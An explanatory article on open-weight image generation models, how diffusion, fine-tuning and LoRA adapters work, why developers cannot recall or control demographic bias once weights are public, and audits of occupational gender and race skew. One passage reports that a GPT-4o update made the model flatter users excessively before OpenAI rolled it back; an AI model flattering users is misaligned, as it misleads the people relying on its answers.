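# Open-source image generation models and the control of harmful bias after release

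## Open image models and the kinds of bias they produce

An open-weight image model generates pictures from written descriptions, and anyone can download and run its trained parameters, or weights. People often call such models open-source, though most developers publish only the weights and not the training data. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was the first to spread widely. Until then, the best-known image generators, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E, were hosted services that users could reach only through the provider's computers, so the provider could block a request or replace the model at any time.

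Open-weight and hosted image models both learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, largely from the web, and they reproduce what is common there, including which people appear as surgeons and which as cleaners. Some of these patterns harm the groups they concern. A company that hosts its model can keep correcting them for as long as it runs the service. The developer of an open-weight model can do far less about them after release, because each person with a copy chooses which filters to run and how to train it further.

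### From a prompt to a picture

Most open-weight image models in wide use are diffusion models, as Faisal notes in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (2026). A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the developer takes a captioned picture, compresses it into a smaller grid of numbers, and mixes in random noise $\varepsilon$ to get a noisy grid $z_t$, where $t$ marks how much noise went in. A network, the denoiser, receives the noisy grid, the value of $t$ and an encoding $c$ of the caption, and estimates the noise. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to shrink the squared error

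$$\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

over an enormous number of pictures. The makers of Stable Diffusion took theirs from LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion image-caption pairs from the web.

To generate a picture, the program runs the process the other way:

1. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that stand for its meaning.
2. The program fills a grid with random noise. A number called the seed fixes which noise, so the same seed and settings give the same picture again.
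3. The denoiser estimates the noise in the grid and the program subtracts part of it. This step repeats, often dozens of times. In its model card for Krea 2 (2026), the image-tool company Krea gives an example with 52 steps.
4. A decoder expands the cleaned grid into a full-size image.

At each step the program usually makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and multiplies the difference between them by a factor called the guidance scale. A higher scale makes pictures match the prompt more closely but vary somewhat less. In newer models, including the FLUX family, the network learns to predict the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise, but the loop is much the same.

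A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" does not specify the doctor's gender, ethnicity or age, so these vary with the random seed. Over many seeds, the share of images showing each group settles to a value that depends on the model's weights and the guidance scale. A single image cannot show that share. No single weight stores a link between doctors and men. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, the link could be spread across both the denoiser, which had 860 million parameters, and the text encoder, which had 123 million. The encoder was CLIP, which OpenAI had already trained on a separate, unpublished collection, so associations reached Stable Diffusion from two bodies of data.

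### What people can do with downloaded weights

The simplest way to use an open image model is to run it at home. The German company Black Forest Labs, founded in 2024 by former Stability AI researchers, makes the FLUX models. Its *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports that a build with weights rounded to 8-bit numbers runs on Nvidia gaming cards with as little as 8 GB of memory, and that a mid-range card finishes a one-megapixel image in under nine seconds. No request leaves the user's computer. The user also controls the seed, the number of steps and the guidance scale, and can supply a "negative prompt" that lists things to keep out of the picture.

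Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of images. Full fine-tuning produces a new checkpoint, a complete set of weights that can generate images by itself. DreamBooth, a 2022 method from Google Research and Boston University, fine-tunes a model on a handful of photographs of one person or object and links the subject to a rare word, which users can then include in prompts to generate that subject. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a compact set of corrections to them, which the user saves as a small separate file, called an adapter, and loads on top of a checkpoint. Textual inversion, which researchers at Tel Aviv University developed with Nvidia's support, trains only the numbers that represent a new, made-up word. It can therefore steer the model only toward things the weights can already produce, while DreamBooth and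 LoRA can add new ones. All of these methods can increase or reduce bias. For example, people have used textual inversion to reduce a model's biases, while a LoRA trained on pictures of one narrow type of person can increase them.

Developers now expect and encourage fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs published a base checkpoint of FLUX 3 Image Klein for this purpose, and two common toolkits supported LoRA training for it the day it was released. Krea recommends training adapters on its base checkpoint, Krea 2 Raw, and loading them on the faster Krea 2 Turbo, so an adapter can be used on a checkpoint other than the one it was trained on.

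Users can also merge two checkpoints of the same design by averaging their weights, for instance $\lambda W_A + (1-\lambda) W_B$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Merging requires no images, so there is no new training set to inspect. Users can also republish models, with or without changes. Ideogram, a Toronto company, gated its 2026 model on Hugging Face, so users must request access or accept terms before downloading it. Unsloth posted an unmodified copy of the weights, *ideogram-4-fp8*, under the same licence so that people could download it without the gate. Felldude's *Krea 2 Raw* is a version of Krea's model with a reworked text encoder and decoder.

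### Degrees of openness

"Open" covers a range of release arrangements that differ in who may use the model and what outsiders can learn about its bias.

Outsiders who use a hosted model see only the finished images, not what the provider does to the prompt. Two of the FLUX.2 models, Pro and Flex, are offered as hosted services, according to VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux.2 AI image models*. Hosting can alter results even when the weights are public. Black Forest Labs' own service for FLUX 3 Image Klein includes "prompt upsampling", which expands a short prompt into a longer one and may specify a gender or age that the user left open. An audit of the hosted version could then give different figures from an audit of the downloaded model. Baidu, by contrast, released the weights for its own prompt-rewriting tool, the "Prompt Enhancer", according to the *ERNIE-Image Technical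 Report* (2026).

Some companies provide model weights only under contract. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) offers businesses a licence to fine-tune the weights on their own data and run them on their own machines, with support from the company's engineers, while the public gets the hosted version.

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights but restrict their use by licence. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, for example, permits "non-commercial and non-production use". Ideogram sells hosted access to one model, gives self-serve customers the public weights, which are rounded to lower precision, and reserves the full-precision weights for enterprise contracts. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 removes nearly all such limits, including those on commercial use. These terms don't indicate whether a developer discloses its training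 data. For FLUX.2 Dev, which is free to download after registration, the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records "No data source list found."

Few strong models are fully open, meaning that their weights, code and data are all public. One is Princeton University's *i1* (2026), which has 3 billion parameters. The team trained it only on publicly available datasets and released it with its training code and data-processing pipeline. It scores close to leading models on five benchmarks and beats the best earlier fully open model by an average of 29.5 percentage points. Researchers therefore have less reason to cite weak performance when they study bias only in models with secret data.

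### The models from 2022 to 2026

The CompVis group at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed Stable Diffusion with computing power from Stability AI, which published the later versions. These included the larger Stable Diffusion XL in July 2023 and version 3.5 in October 2024. Three of the original researchers left to found Black Forest Labs, which released FLUX.1 in August 2024 in three editions, each with its own licence terms. The company still licenses versions of a model differently. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]* puts the 4-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0 and the 9-billion version under a non-commercial licence.

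Chinese developers also released large models under permissive licences. Alibaba's first Qwen-Image had 20 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, as Willison reported in *Qwen-Image* (2025). Its successor, Qwen-Image-2.1, has 7 billion parameters and no longer has the Apache licence, according to Developpez.com's *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) still describes it as open-source.

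Two firms that had mainly sold hosted generation released weights in June 2026. Ideogram (2026) described Ideogram 4.0 as the first of its main models with open weights and told business customers that the weights, fine-tuned versions and all requests would stay on the customers' own machines. Anyone can download and fine-tune the model, but commercial use requires a paid licence (The Decoder, *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*). Krea released Krea 2 the same month. Black Forest Labs announced its next generation in early access in July (*FLUX 3*, 2026) and released the small open-weight version in October.

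| Model | Release | Developer | Terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | August 2022 | CompVis, Runway, Stability AI | Free download, some uses forbidden |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | Stability AI | Company's community licence |
| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | Black Forest Labs | Schnell: Apache 2.0; Dev: non-commercial; Pro: hosted only |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 |
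| FLUX.2 Dev | November 2025 | Black Forest Labs | Non-commercial |
| FLUX.2 klein | January 2026 | Black Forest Labs | 4B: Apache 2.0; 9B: non-commercial |
| Ideogram 4.0 | 3 June 2026 | Ideogram | Paid licence for commercial use |
| Krea 2 | 22 June 2026 | Krea | Community licence that requires content filtering |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | Alibaba | No longer Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 15 October 2026 | Black Forest Labs | "FLUX Kommunity License" |
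| Nemotron-Labs-Image | 25 November 2026 | Nvidia | Non-commercial research and evaluation |

The most recent of these, Nvidia's, builds a picture token by token, much as a language model builds a sentence, rather than by diffusion. It is free to download but can be impractical to run, since Nvidia's reference set-up uses four data-centre cards with 80 GB of memory each, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026).

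Many of these releases pair a base checkpoint with a "distilled" one that the developer has retrained to generate images in fewer steps. Krea calls its undistilled checkpoint "diverse and highly malleable", and Black Forest Labs says the base versions of FLUX.2 klein offer the most diversity. Both companies mean variety of images in general, and neither gives figures for diversity among the people shown. Still, a bias measurement on one checkpoint may not hold for the other.

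### Four things that go by the name of harmful bias

Demographic skew is the gap between a group's share of the generated images and a stated reference share. If someone runs the prompt "a photo of a chief executive" with a hundred different seeds and 93 of the images show men, the set is skewed relative to a reference of one half. A safety filter is a classifier that blocks prompts or finished images one at a time, so it has difficulty catching skew, because each image is unobjectionable on its own.

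A stereotyped depiction ties a group to a fixed role, setting or trait that the prompt did not specify. For example, a model might generate a mud hut nearly every time it is given the prompt "an African family at home". Depictions can be stereotyped even when groups appear in equal numbers. A hundred pictures of office meetings could show as many women as men and still have the men speaking and the women taking notes.

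Sexualised depiction of one group means that the model adds nudity, revealing clothes or suggestive poses to images of one group but not others when the prompts are otherwise identical. An auditor can test for this by changing one word in a prompt, for example from "a portrait of a male scientist" to "a portrait of a female scientist", and comparing how often each version produces sexualised images.

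Unlike the biases above, hateful imagery made on request, such as an antisemitic caricature, is what the user wants. The natural measure is the share of such requests that succeed. The usual remedies are filters and concept erasure, a change to the model's weights meant to stop it drawing a given thing; rebalancing the people in ordinary pictures would not help.

Developers' safety work covers the four unevenly. Krea's model card lists sexually explicit content, non-consensual intimate imagery and child safety among the risks it tested, along with unspecified "other high-risk content categories". It mentions neither demographic skew nor stereotypes. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* describes pre-release work on unlawful content, such as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. A model may therefore be described as having passed safety testing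 without having been tested for demographic bias.

### Why demographic skew needs a reference

A share on its own is only a description. It becomes a skew when someone subtracts a reference from it:

$$\text{skew} = p_{\text{generated}} - p_{\text{reference}}$$

Researchers commonly measure bias against one of three references: parity between groups, labour statistics for the occupation in the prompt, or the training data. The choice can change whether a model is judged biased. Suppose that 95 of 100 images for "a photo of a nurse" show women, while women make up 88% of nurses in the country concerned and appear in 97% of the training pictures with comparable captions. Suppose a developer then applies a debiasing edit, a change to the weights meant to balance the groups, and the share of images showing women falls to 50%.

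| Reference | Reference share of women | Skew before the edit | Skew after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | +45 points | 0 |
| Labour statistics | 88% | +7 points | −38 points |
| Training data | 97% | −2 points | −47 points |

The original model is badly skewed under the first standard and slightly skewed under the second. Under the third, it shows no bias amplification, meaning its output is no more skewed than the training data for comparable descriptions. Whether the edit is a complete success or a serious distortion therefore depends on the standard used.

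Smaller gaps also take more images to measure. With 100 images and a share of 95%, the margin of error is about 4 points in either direction, so the 2-point difference from the training data could be due to chance. Measuring the share to within 2 points would take nearly 500 images for that one prompt. All of these figures also depend on a person's or a classifier's judgement of the gender or ethnicity a face appears to have, because the people in the images are not real and cannot be asked.

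Parity, or equal shares for each group, is the simplest baseline for measuring bias and needs no outside data. It works reasonably well for comparing women and men, but for ethnicity the result depends on how many categories the researcher recognises, and equal shares would match no actual population. Labour statistics provide a factual baseline, at least for prompts about jobs, but they vary by country and year, while a downloaded model can be used anywhere. A model that matched them perfectly would also keep showing children that engineers are mostly men, which makes them a poor target for anyone who thinks pictures should widen people's expectations.

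Comparing a model's outputs with its training data answers a narrower question: how much skew the model itself added. This comparison is the one to use when dividing responsibility between the data and the training method, but it is also the hardest to make from outside. LAION-5B was public, so researchers could search and count the captions used to train Stable Diffusion, although they had no access to CLIP's training images. They can do the same with *i1*'s public datasets. Black Forest Labs has not disclosed FLUX's training data, so outside researchers can measure those models' skew against parity or labour statistics but cannot test whether the models amplify skew in the data.

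## Why control over bias weakens once the weights are public

A developer can act on an image model's bias through the training data, the weights, the software that ships with the model, and the hosted service, if there is one. Once the weights are public, people can run the model outside the hosted service, without the shipped software, and can edit the weights themselves. The original training data has already shaped the weights, but anyone can now train the model on additional data. Because nobody can recall the released copies, copies with a fault discovered later remain in circulation.

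| Place | What a developer can do about bias there | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Choose, balance and caption the pictures | Effects stay in the weights; users can train on more pictures |
| Weights | Train further, or apply a debiasing edit | Anyone with a copy can change them again |
| Shipped software | Add a filter or a prompt rewriter | Each user decides whether to run it |
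| Hosted service | Rewrite prompts, count results, replace the model | Reaches only the requests sent to it |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes most of this case for all open-weight models, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave a similar list earlier. Both papers are mainly about misuse, where somebody wants the harmful output. Parts of the argument change when applied to demographic skew, which usually nobody wants.

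### Shipped software and the pull of defaults

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in 2022, it put a safety filter in the software around the model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the filter as "included by default" and adds that users can readily adjust its parameters. The weights were a separate file of a few gigabytes that worked just as well without the filter. Casper and colleagues call such external safeguards trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

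Most people probably leave a model's defaults unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over a hundred experts helped to write, says that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. Download counts weakly support this. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, were of models that people had adapted at least twice. That figure covers all types of model on the site, including language models, and excludes models adapted only once.

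For demographic skew, this objection is strong. A person who types "a doctor" and accepts the first result doesn't mind a balanced model, so a developer who ships one reaches nearly everyone who keeps the defaults. A skewed model reaches the same people. Losing the filter matters little here because it was unlikely to catch skew. A prompt rewriter could correct skew, but a user who runs the weights alone in another program may drop the rewriter without deciding to.

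The default may also be set by someone other than the original developer, because many people download a checkpoint that a stranger has fine-tuned and keep that stranger's settings. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models whose makers advertise them for purposes that sharing sites forbid or restrict, mostly sexual content. Twelve of these models had each passed a million downloads, and the most popular had passed 19 million.

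### What stays behind with the hosted service

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three settings in which people run open models: their own computers, rented general-purpose cloud machines, and companies that specialise in hosting models. By default, the developer does not see the output in any of them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers therefore cannot detect patterns of misuse or trace a case back to its source.

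The developer can't see what people generate with public weights, and this is arguably a bigger problem for skew than for abuse. A victim or a journalist can bring the developer a single abusive picture as evidence, but skew shows up only across many pictures. A hosted provider could count the men and women in the results of ten thousand requests for doctors and change its prompt rewriter the next day. When ten thousand people each make one picture at home, nobody has all the pictures to count. The developer can still test the released weights on its own prompts, but it can't learn what people ask for or which adapters they have loaded.

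Some control passes to other companies. Hosting firms know which models they run, so Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with these firms. Model-sharing sites can remove models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but not to motivated ones.

Banning a model from a sharing site does not always make it unavailable. Wang and colleagues collected 23,947 of the models described above from eight sharing sites, counting versions and copies separately. About 41% had mirrors on another site, and about 12% remained accessible after their original site banned them. Two companies that sell online image generation were offering 3,930 of them, so these companies could control access to the models but weren't using that control to keep them out.

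Sharing sites seem to have no rule against demographic skew. Wang and colleagues sorted the prohibitions and restrictions of seven sites into ten categories, including sexual content, violence, hate and harassment, and political misinformation. None of these categories covers a model that draws nearly every doctor as a man.

### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made its hosted GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, and it restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the company's open-weight language model with over three million monthly downloads, which OpenAI could not roll back.

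In August 2024 Runway removed an old, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, calling this a planned deprecation. A researcher had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available, and a Stanford report had named it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The weights are still on Hugging Face, where Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a copy with the same hash (a fingerprint computed from the file) as Runway's upload, which means the two files are identical.

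Once a model's weights are public, its developer has no reliable way to recall or correct the copies people have already downloaded. A developer who finds a bias can publish a corrected checkpoint, but this helps only people who hear of it and choose to download it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update.

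Old models do lose users, and a developer may not need to recall a model that people are abandoning, but some models can stay competitive for over a year. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) reproduces a September 2025 ranking of open-weight image models by user preference. Tencent's HunyuanImage 2.1, released that month, led with a score of 1101, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, released in October 2024, scored 928. On the usual scale for such scores, voters would prefer the newer model's picture about 73% of the time. But FLUX.1 Dev, then 13 months old, ranked fifth with 1044, and voters would prefer HunyuanImage 2.1 to it only about 58% of the time.

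Better successors displace old models, but slowly and unevenly. The Stanford report on the old Stable Diffusion dates from December 2023, a year after version 2 and five months after the much larger Stable Diffusion XL. Users may also dislike what a developer changed. Fortune (2022) reported accusations of censorship over Stable Diffusion 2, which changed how it handled artists and celebrities. Displacement also reduces bias only if the successor is less biased, and rankings of picture quality don't measure that.

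### How fine-tuning picks up traits the captions never mention

Fine-tuning usually keeps the loss from the original training and applies it to new pictures:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $c$ is the encoded caption, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, noise levels and random noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) introduced this simplified form, which gives less weight to nearly clean pictures so that training focuses on the noisier, harder ones.

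Nothing in the formula refers to gender, and yet it teaches gender. Suppose every caption reads "a doctor" and a share $p$ of the pictures show men. The estimate that minimises a squared error is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$\varepsilon^* = \pi\,\varepsilon_m + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_w, \qquad \pi = \frac{p\,f_m(x_t)}{p\,f_m(x_t) + (1-p)\,f_w(x_t)}$$

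Here $\varepsilon_m$ and $\varepsilon_w$ are the best noise estimates if the hidden picture shows a man or a woman, respectively, and $f_m$ and $f_w$ measure how well the noisy grid fits each case. At the start of generation, the grid is almost pure noise and fits both cases equally well, so the two $f$ terms cancel and $\pi \approx p$. The share of men in the training pictures therefore sets the balance in the early steps, while the figure is taking shape. Once the grid starts to resemble a man or a woman, $\pi$ moves towards 1 or 0 and the remaining steps fill in the details.

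If men appear in a share $p$ of the training pictures captioned "a doctor", a perfectly trained network given that prompt would draw men in a share $p$ of its pictures over many seeds. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann et al., 2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, describes such models as learning the distribution of the data and says that, with captions, they can learn the distribution for each caption. The same applies to age, skin tone, clothing and background. If a trait is common in the pictures but missing from the captions, training links it to the words that are there. With the caption "a male doctor", the network could link the trait to "male" and change its output for "a doctor" less, although some change would probably remain because the two prompts share weights.

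In a hypothetical example, a model draws men 60% of the time when prompted with "a doctor". A user fine-tunes it on 50 portraits to copy their lighting. All are captioned "a doctor", and 48 show men. The loss is now lowest when 96% of the doctors drawn are men, so training moves the share from 60% towards 96%. How far it moves depends on the length of training and the learning rate. The user may never notice the change, because most of the doctors the model drew were already men.

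### What DreamBooth's extra term holds in place

DreamBooth depends on the same effect. Its captions pair a rare word with a class noun, as in "a [V] dog", and the model learns one particular dog's markings even though no caption describes them. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports two side effects. The model gradually forgets how to draw other members of the class, which is called language drift, and its images become less varied, falling back on the poses and views in the training photographs.

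Their remedy adds a second term to the loss, which they call prior preservation. In the notation used above:

$$\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert \varepsilon' - \varepsilon_\theta(x'_{t'}, t', c') \rVert^2$$

Before fine-tuning, the program uses the unchanged model to generate the pictures $x'$ in the second term, about 1,000 of them, from the plain class prompt $c'$, such as "a dog". It then trains the model on these alongside the user's photographs. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the generated pictures count, and Ruiz and colleagues found that $\lambda = 1$ works well.

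In the invented doctor example, the 50 portraits are now captioned "a [V] doctor". The unchanged model generates 1,000 pictures for "a doctor", and about 600 show men. The second term then keeps "a doctor" near 60% men while "a [V] doctor" moves towards 96%. The term therefore preserves whatever balance the model had before, good or bad. It would help preserve a debiasing edit for doctors, provided the edited model generated the 1,000 pictures, but it would not do the same for nurses or judges.

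A user may not be able to fix a skew by replacing the model's own pictures with a balanced set of real photographs. *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025) reports such a replacement, though not to correct bias. Training with two collections of Flickr portraits produced visible artefacts, which the paper attributes to the photographs differing too much from what Stable Diffusion generates for the class word. This is one negative result, and the photographs surely differed from the model's pictures in many ways besides who was in them. A balanced set generated by the model itself might do better.

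### Adapters: small files with a strength setting

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed the LoRA method for language models, to make fine-tuning cheaper. The adapter holds a correction to each chosen matrix of weights $W$:

$$W' = W + s \cdot BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing. The scale $s$ sets the adapter's strength, and many image programs let the user choose it for each picture.

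A 1024 × 1024 matrix has 1,048,576 parameters. A rank-8 correction needs 1024 × 8 for $B$ and 8 × 1024 for $A$, a total of 16,384, or one sixty-fourth as many. The saving can be much larger, as when Hu and colleagues cut the stored file for the language model GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB. Files this small cost almost nothing to host or share, and withdrawing a checkpoint does not remove any of the adapters made for it.

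If the invented fine-tuning on 50 portraits took the form of an adapter and reached its full 96% at $s = 1$, and if the effect on the share of men were linear in $s$, the share would be

$$60 + 36s \text{ per cent}$$

and half strength would give 78%. Real models won't follow the line exactly. The weights change in proportion to $s$ but the pictures don't, and at $s = 1.2$ the formula would give an impossible 103%. The point that survives is that one file can produce many levels of skew, so an audit of a model with an adapter has to state the strength. On the same assumption a negative strength would reduce the share of men, reaching 50% at about $s = -0.28$. An adapter can be a tool for correcting bias too.

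Users can also add $BA$ into $W$ permanently and publish the result as an ordinary checkpoint, with no separate adapter left to inspect. After a few rounds of this and of merging checkpoints, it is hard to tell whose choice produced a given skew. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that long chains of modification and redistribution, often across several countries, make it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

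The formula also helps explain why old models stay in use. $BA$ must have the same shape as $W$, so an adapter generally fits only the design it was made for, and a user with a large collection of adapters has a reason to keep the old base. Wang and colleagues name Illustrious and NoobAI, both derived from Stable Diffusion XL, as popular bases, although newer designs such as FLUX.1 have been available since 2024.

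### Friction and unintended changes

People can fine-tune most image models with modest skill and hardware. In 2022, a DreamBooth run on Stable Diffusion took Ruiz and colleagues about five minutes on a single data-centre card. The largest models require enough skill and hardware to deter people, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that misuse of frontier open-weight models will therefore be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image, which uses four data-centre cards, is perhaps in that class.

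Friction is also poorly suited to preventing skew. It can deter people who intend harm and might give up, but the photographer in the invented example intends no harm and has a good reason to finish the job. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that debiasing edits weaken even when the later training is unrelated to them. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) found the same for edits against unsafe content. Casper and colleagues argue that protections against tampering can at best make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. To protect against accidental skew, a developer would have to make ordinary fine-tuning burdensome too, although it is much of the reason for releasing weights.

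The freedom to retrain a model can also help reduce bias. With a hosted model, the provider alone decides what counts as acceptable output. Kapoor and colleagues list sharing that decision more widely as a benefit of openness. A group that the model portrays badly can train a correction without asking the developer, although it can't make other users load that correction.

### What the training data can and cannot fix in advance

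Of the four places, the training data looks the most durable, because a user can't switch off filtering that was done before training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that removing harmful examples before training can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added afterwards. The evidence that Casper and colleagues review, mostly from language models, is more mixed. Filtering out whole fields of science seems to give lasting protection, while filtering out simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not.

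Demographic skew is probably a tendency of the model rather than a gap in its knowledge. Filtering training data works by keeping knowledge out of the model, so that anyone fine-tuning it has to supply what is missing. But a model that draws men and women equally often as doctors must already be able to draw both, so developers can't prevent skew by withholding knowledge. Balanced training data can set each share at 50% at release, but fine-tuning on 50 portraits can still start to shift it.

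## Audits of what released models draw by default

The open-weight models that researchers have tested draw men and women in very unequal numbers for most occupations by default. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. The share of men was within about ten percentage points of 50% in only 16 of the 80 combinations of version and occupation.

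An auditor usually starts with a fixed list of prompts, most of which leave open the gender, ethnicity or age of the people shown. The auditor then generates many images per prompt with different seeds, labels the people in them, and compares each group's share with a reference such as parity or labour statistics. If the model's weights are public, anyone can repeat the audit on them years later.

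Auditors have to divide their computing budget between testing more prompts and generating more images per prompt. Gupta and Brown generated 100 images per occupation and model, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points at worst. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked beyond occupations. They wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday activities, objects and settings, and generated 200 images per prompt with each of five models. They discarded images that showed nobody or people of different genders, which left 2,293,295. Women appeared mostly in caring and people-centred scenes, and men in technical or physical work. Women were also under-represented in scenes about money.

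### Labels and their errors

The people in these images are not real, so a label records only how a face looks to the rater or program that assigned it. That is arguably the right thing to measure for stereotypes, since viewers also go by looks, but the result depends on the categories available. Gupta and Brown used the face classifier DeepFace, which labelled 59% of their images white, 9% Middle Eastern and 6% Latino Hispanic. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that puts all three groups into one category, which would raise Gupta and Brown's 59% to 74%. Both classifiers offer only two genders.

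Some auditors have people label the images. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) combined human raters with automated labels for DALL-E 2 and the first Stable Diffusion. Human labelling is too slow for millions of images, so many auditors use a program and check a sample by hand. These checks can be limited. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, one of the two authors checked 50 images and agreed with DeepFace's labels on 48.

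Even an accurate classifier distorts the shares. If a model draws women in a share $p$ of its images, and the classifier is right about women with probability $\alpha_w$ and about men with probability $\alpha_m$, the auditor will on average measure

$$\hat p = p\,\alpha_w + (1-p)(1-\alpha_m)$$

If a classifier identifies both women and men with 97% accuracy, a model that draws women 10% of the time will appear to draw them 12.4% of the time, because the men misclassified as women outnumber the women misclassified as men. Equal error rates pull results towards 50% and make a strong skew look milder, while unequal ones can push results either way. An auditor who knows both accuracies can calculate the true share from the measured one.

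Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested a correction for classifier error on hand-labelled generated images. For one face generator, the gender share estimated with a classifier of about 97% accuracy was off by 4.98% of the true value, and the correction cut this error to 0.62%. For Stable Diffusion, with a different classifier, the uncorrected errors ranged from 1.49% to 9.14%. Teo and colleagues point out that some published debiasing methods had reported improvements smaller than these errors.

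Classifiers seem to work well on images from newer models. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) prompted FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 for small groups of a stated race and gender, such as three Black women, and compared the classifiers' labels with the prompts. FairFace and CLIP were right on gender more than 99% of the time and on race 95–96% of the time. DeepFace was right on gender 93% of the time and on race 88% of the time. These faces were probably easier than average to classify, since a prompt that names a group is likely to produce a typical-looking member of it.

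Errors of this size can't account for the largest gaps. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that the racial mix of eight models differed from the reference by a total variation distance of 0.23 to 0.81, so 23% to 81% of the faces would have to change category to match it. Four of the models drew no young Black women, and the other four drew them in 1.3% of images. If age, gender and race had varied independently, the expected figure would have been 5.27%. A classifier would have to err in the same direction on all three traits to produce that gap by mistake. But a difference of three or four points between two models deserves little weight without a correction.

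### Early audits of Stable Diffusion

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, tried to avoid labelling people altogether. They first generated 2,040 images from 68 prompts, which combined four gender phrases (including the unspecified "person") with 17 ethnicity phrases. A program turned each image into a list of numbers describing the person's appearance, and a clustering method sorted the images by similarity into 24 groups. The researchers then generated portraits for 146 occupations and assigned each portrait to the nearest group. They say, for example, that a portrait resembles the images that prompts for Black women tend to produce, not that it is a picture of a Black woman.

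The largest group, which consisted mostly of images from prompts for white men, took in 40.1% of the occupational portraits from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2 combined. To compare the models with the US workforce, Luccioni and colleagues ranked the occupations by the share of women in them and cut the list into fifths, then did the same for Black workers. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 the results were:

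| Fifth of occupations | Women in US workforce | Images in "woman" groups | Black workers in US workforce | Images in "Black" groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 7.5% | 8.5% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| Second | 26.5% | 15.2% | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| Middle | 47.1% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| Fourth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 14.4% | 11.2% |
| Highest | 86.8% | 83.0% | 22.1% | 16.8% |

The model came close to the real share of women in occupations that are nearly all men or nearly all women, but fell short by 11 to 15 percentage points in mixed occupations. Gupta and Brown later found a larger shortfall for scientists. Women make up 48% of US scientists, by the broad official category they used, but between 1% and 18% of the scientists their four models drew.

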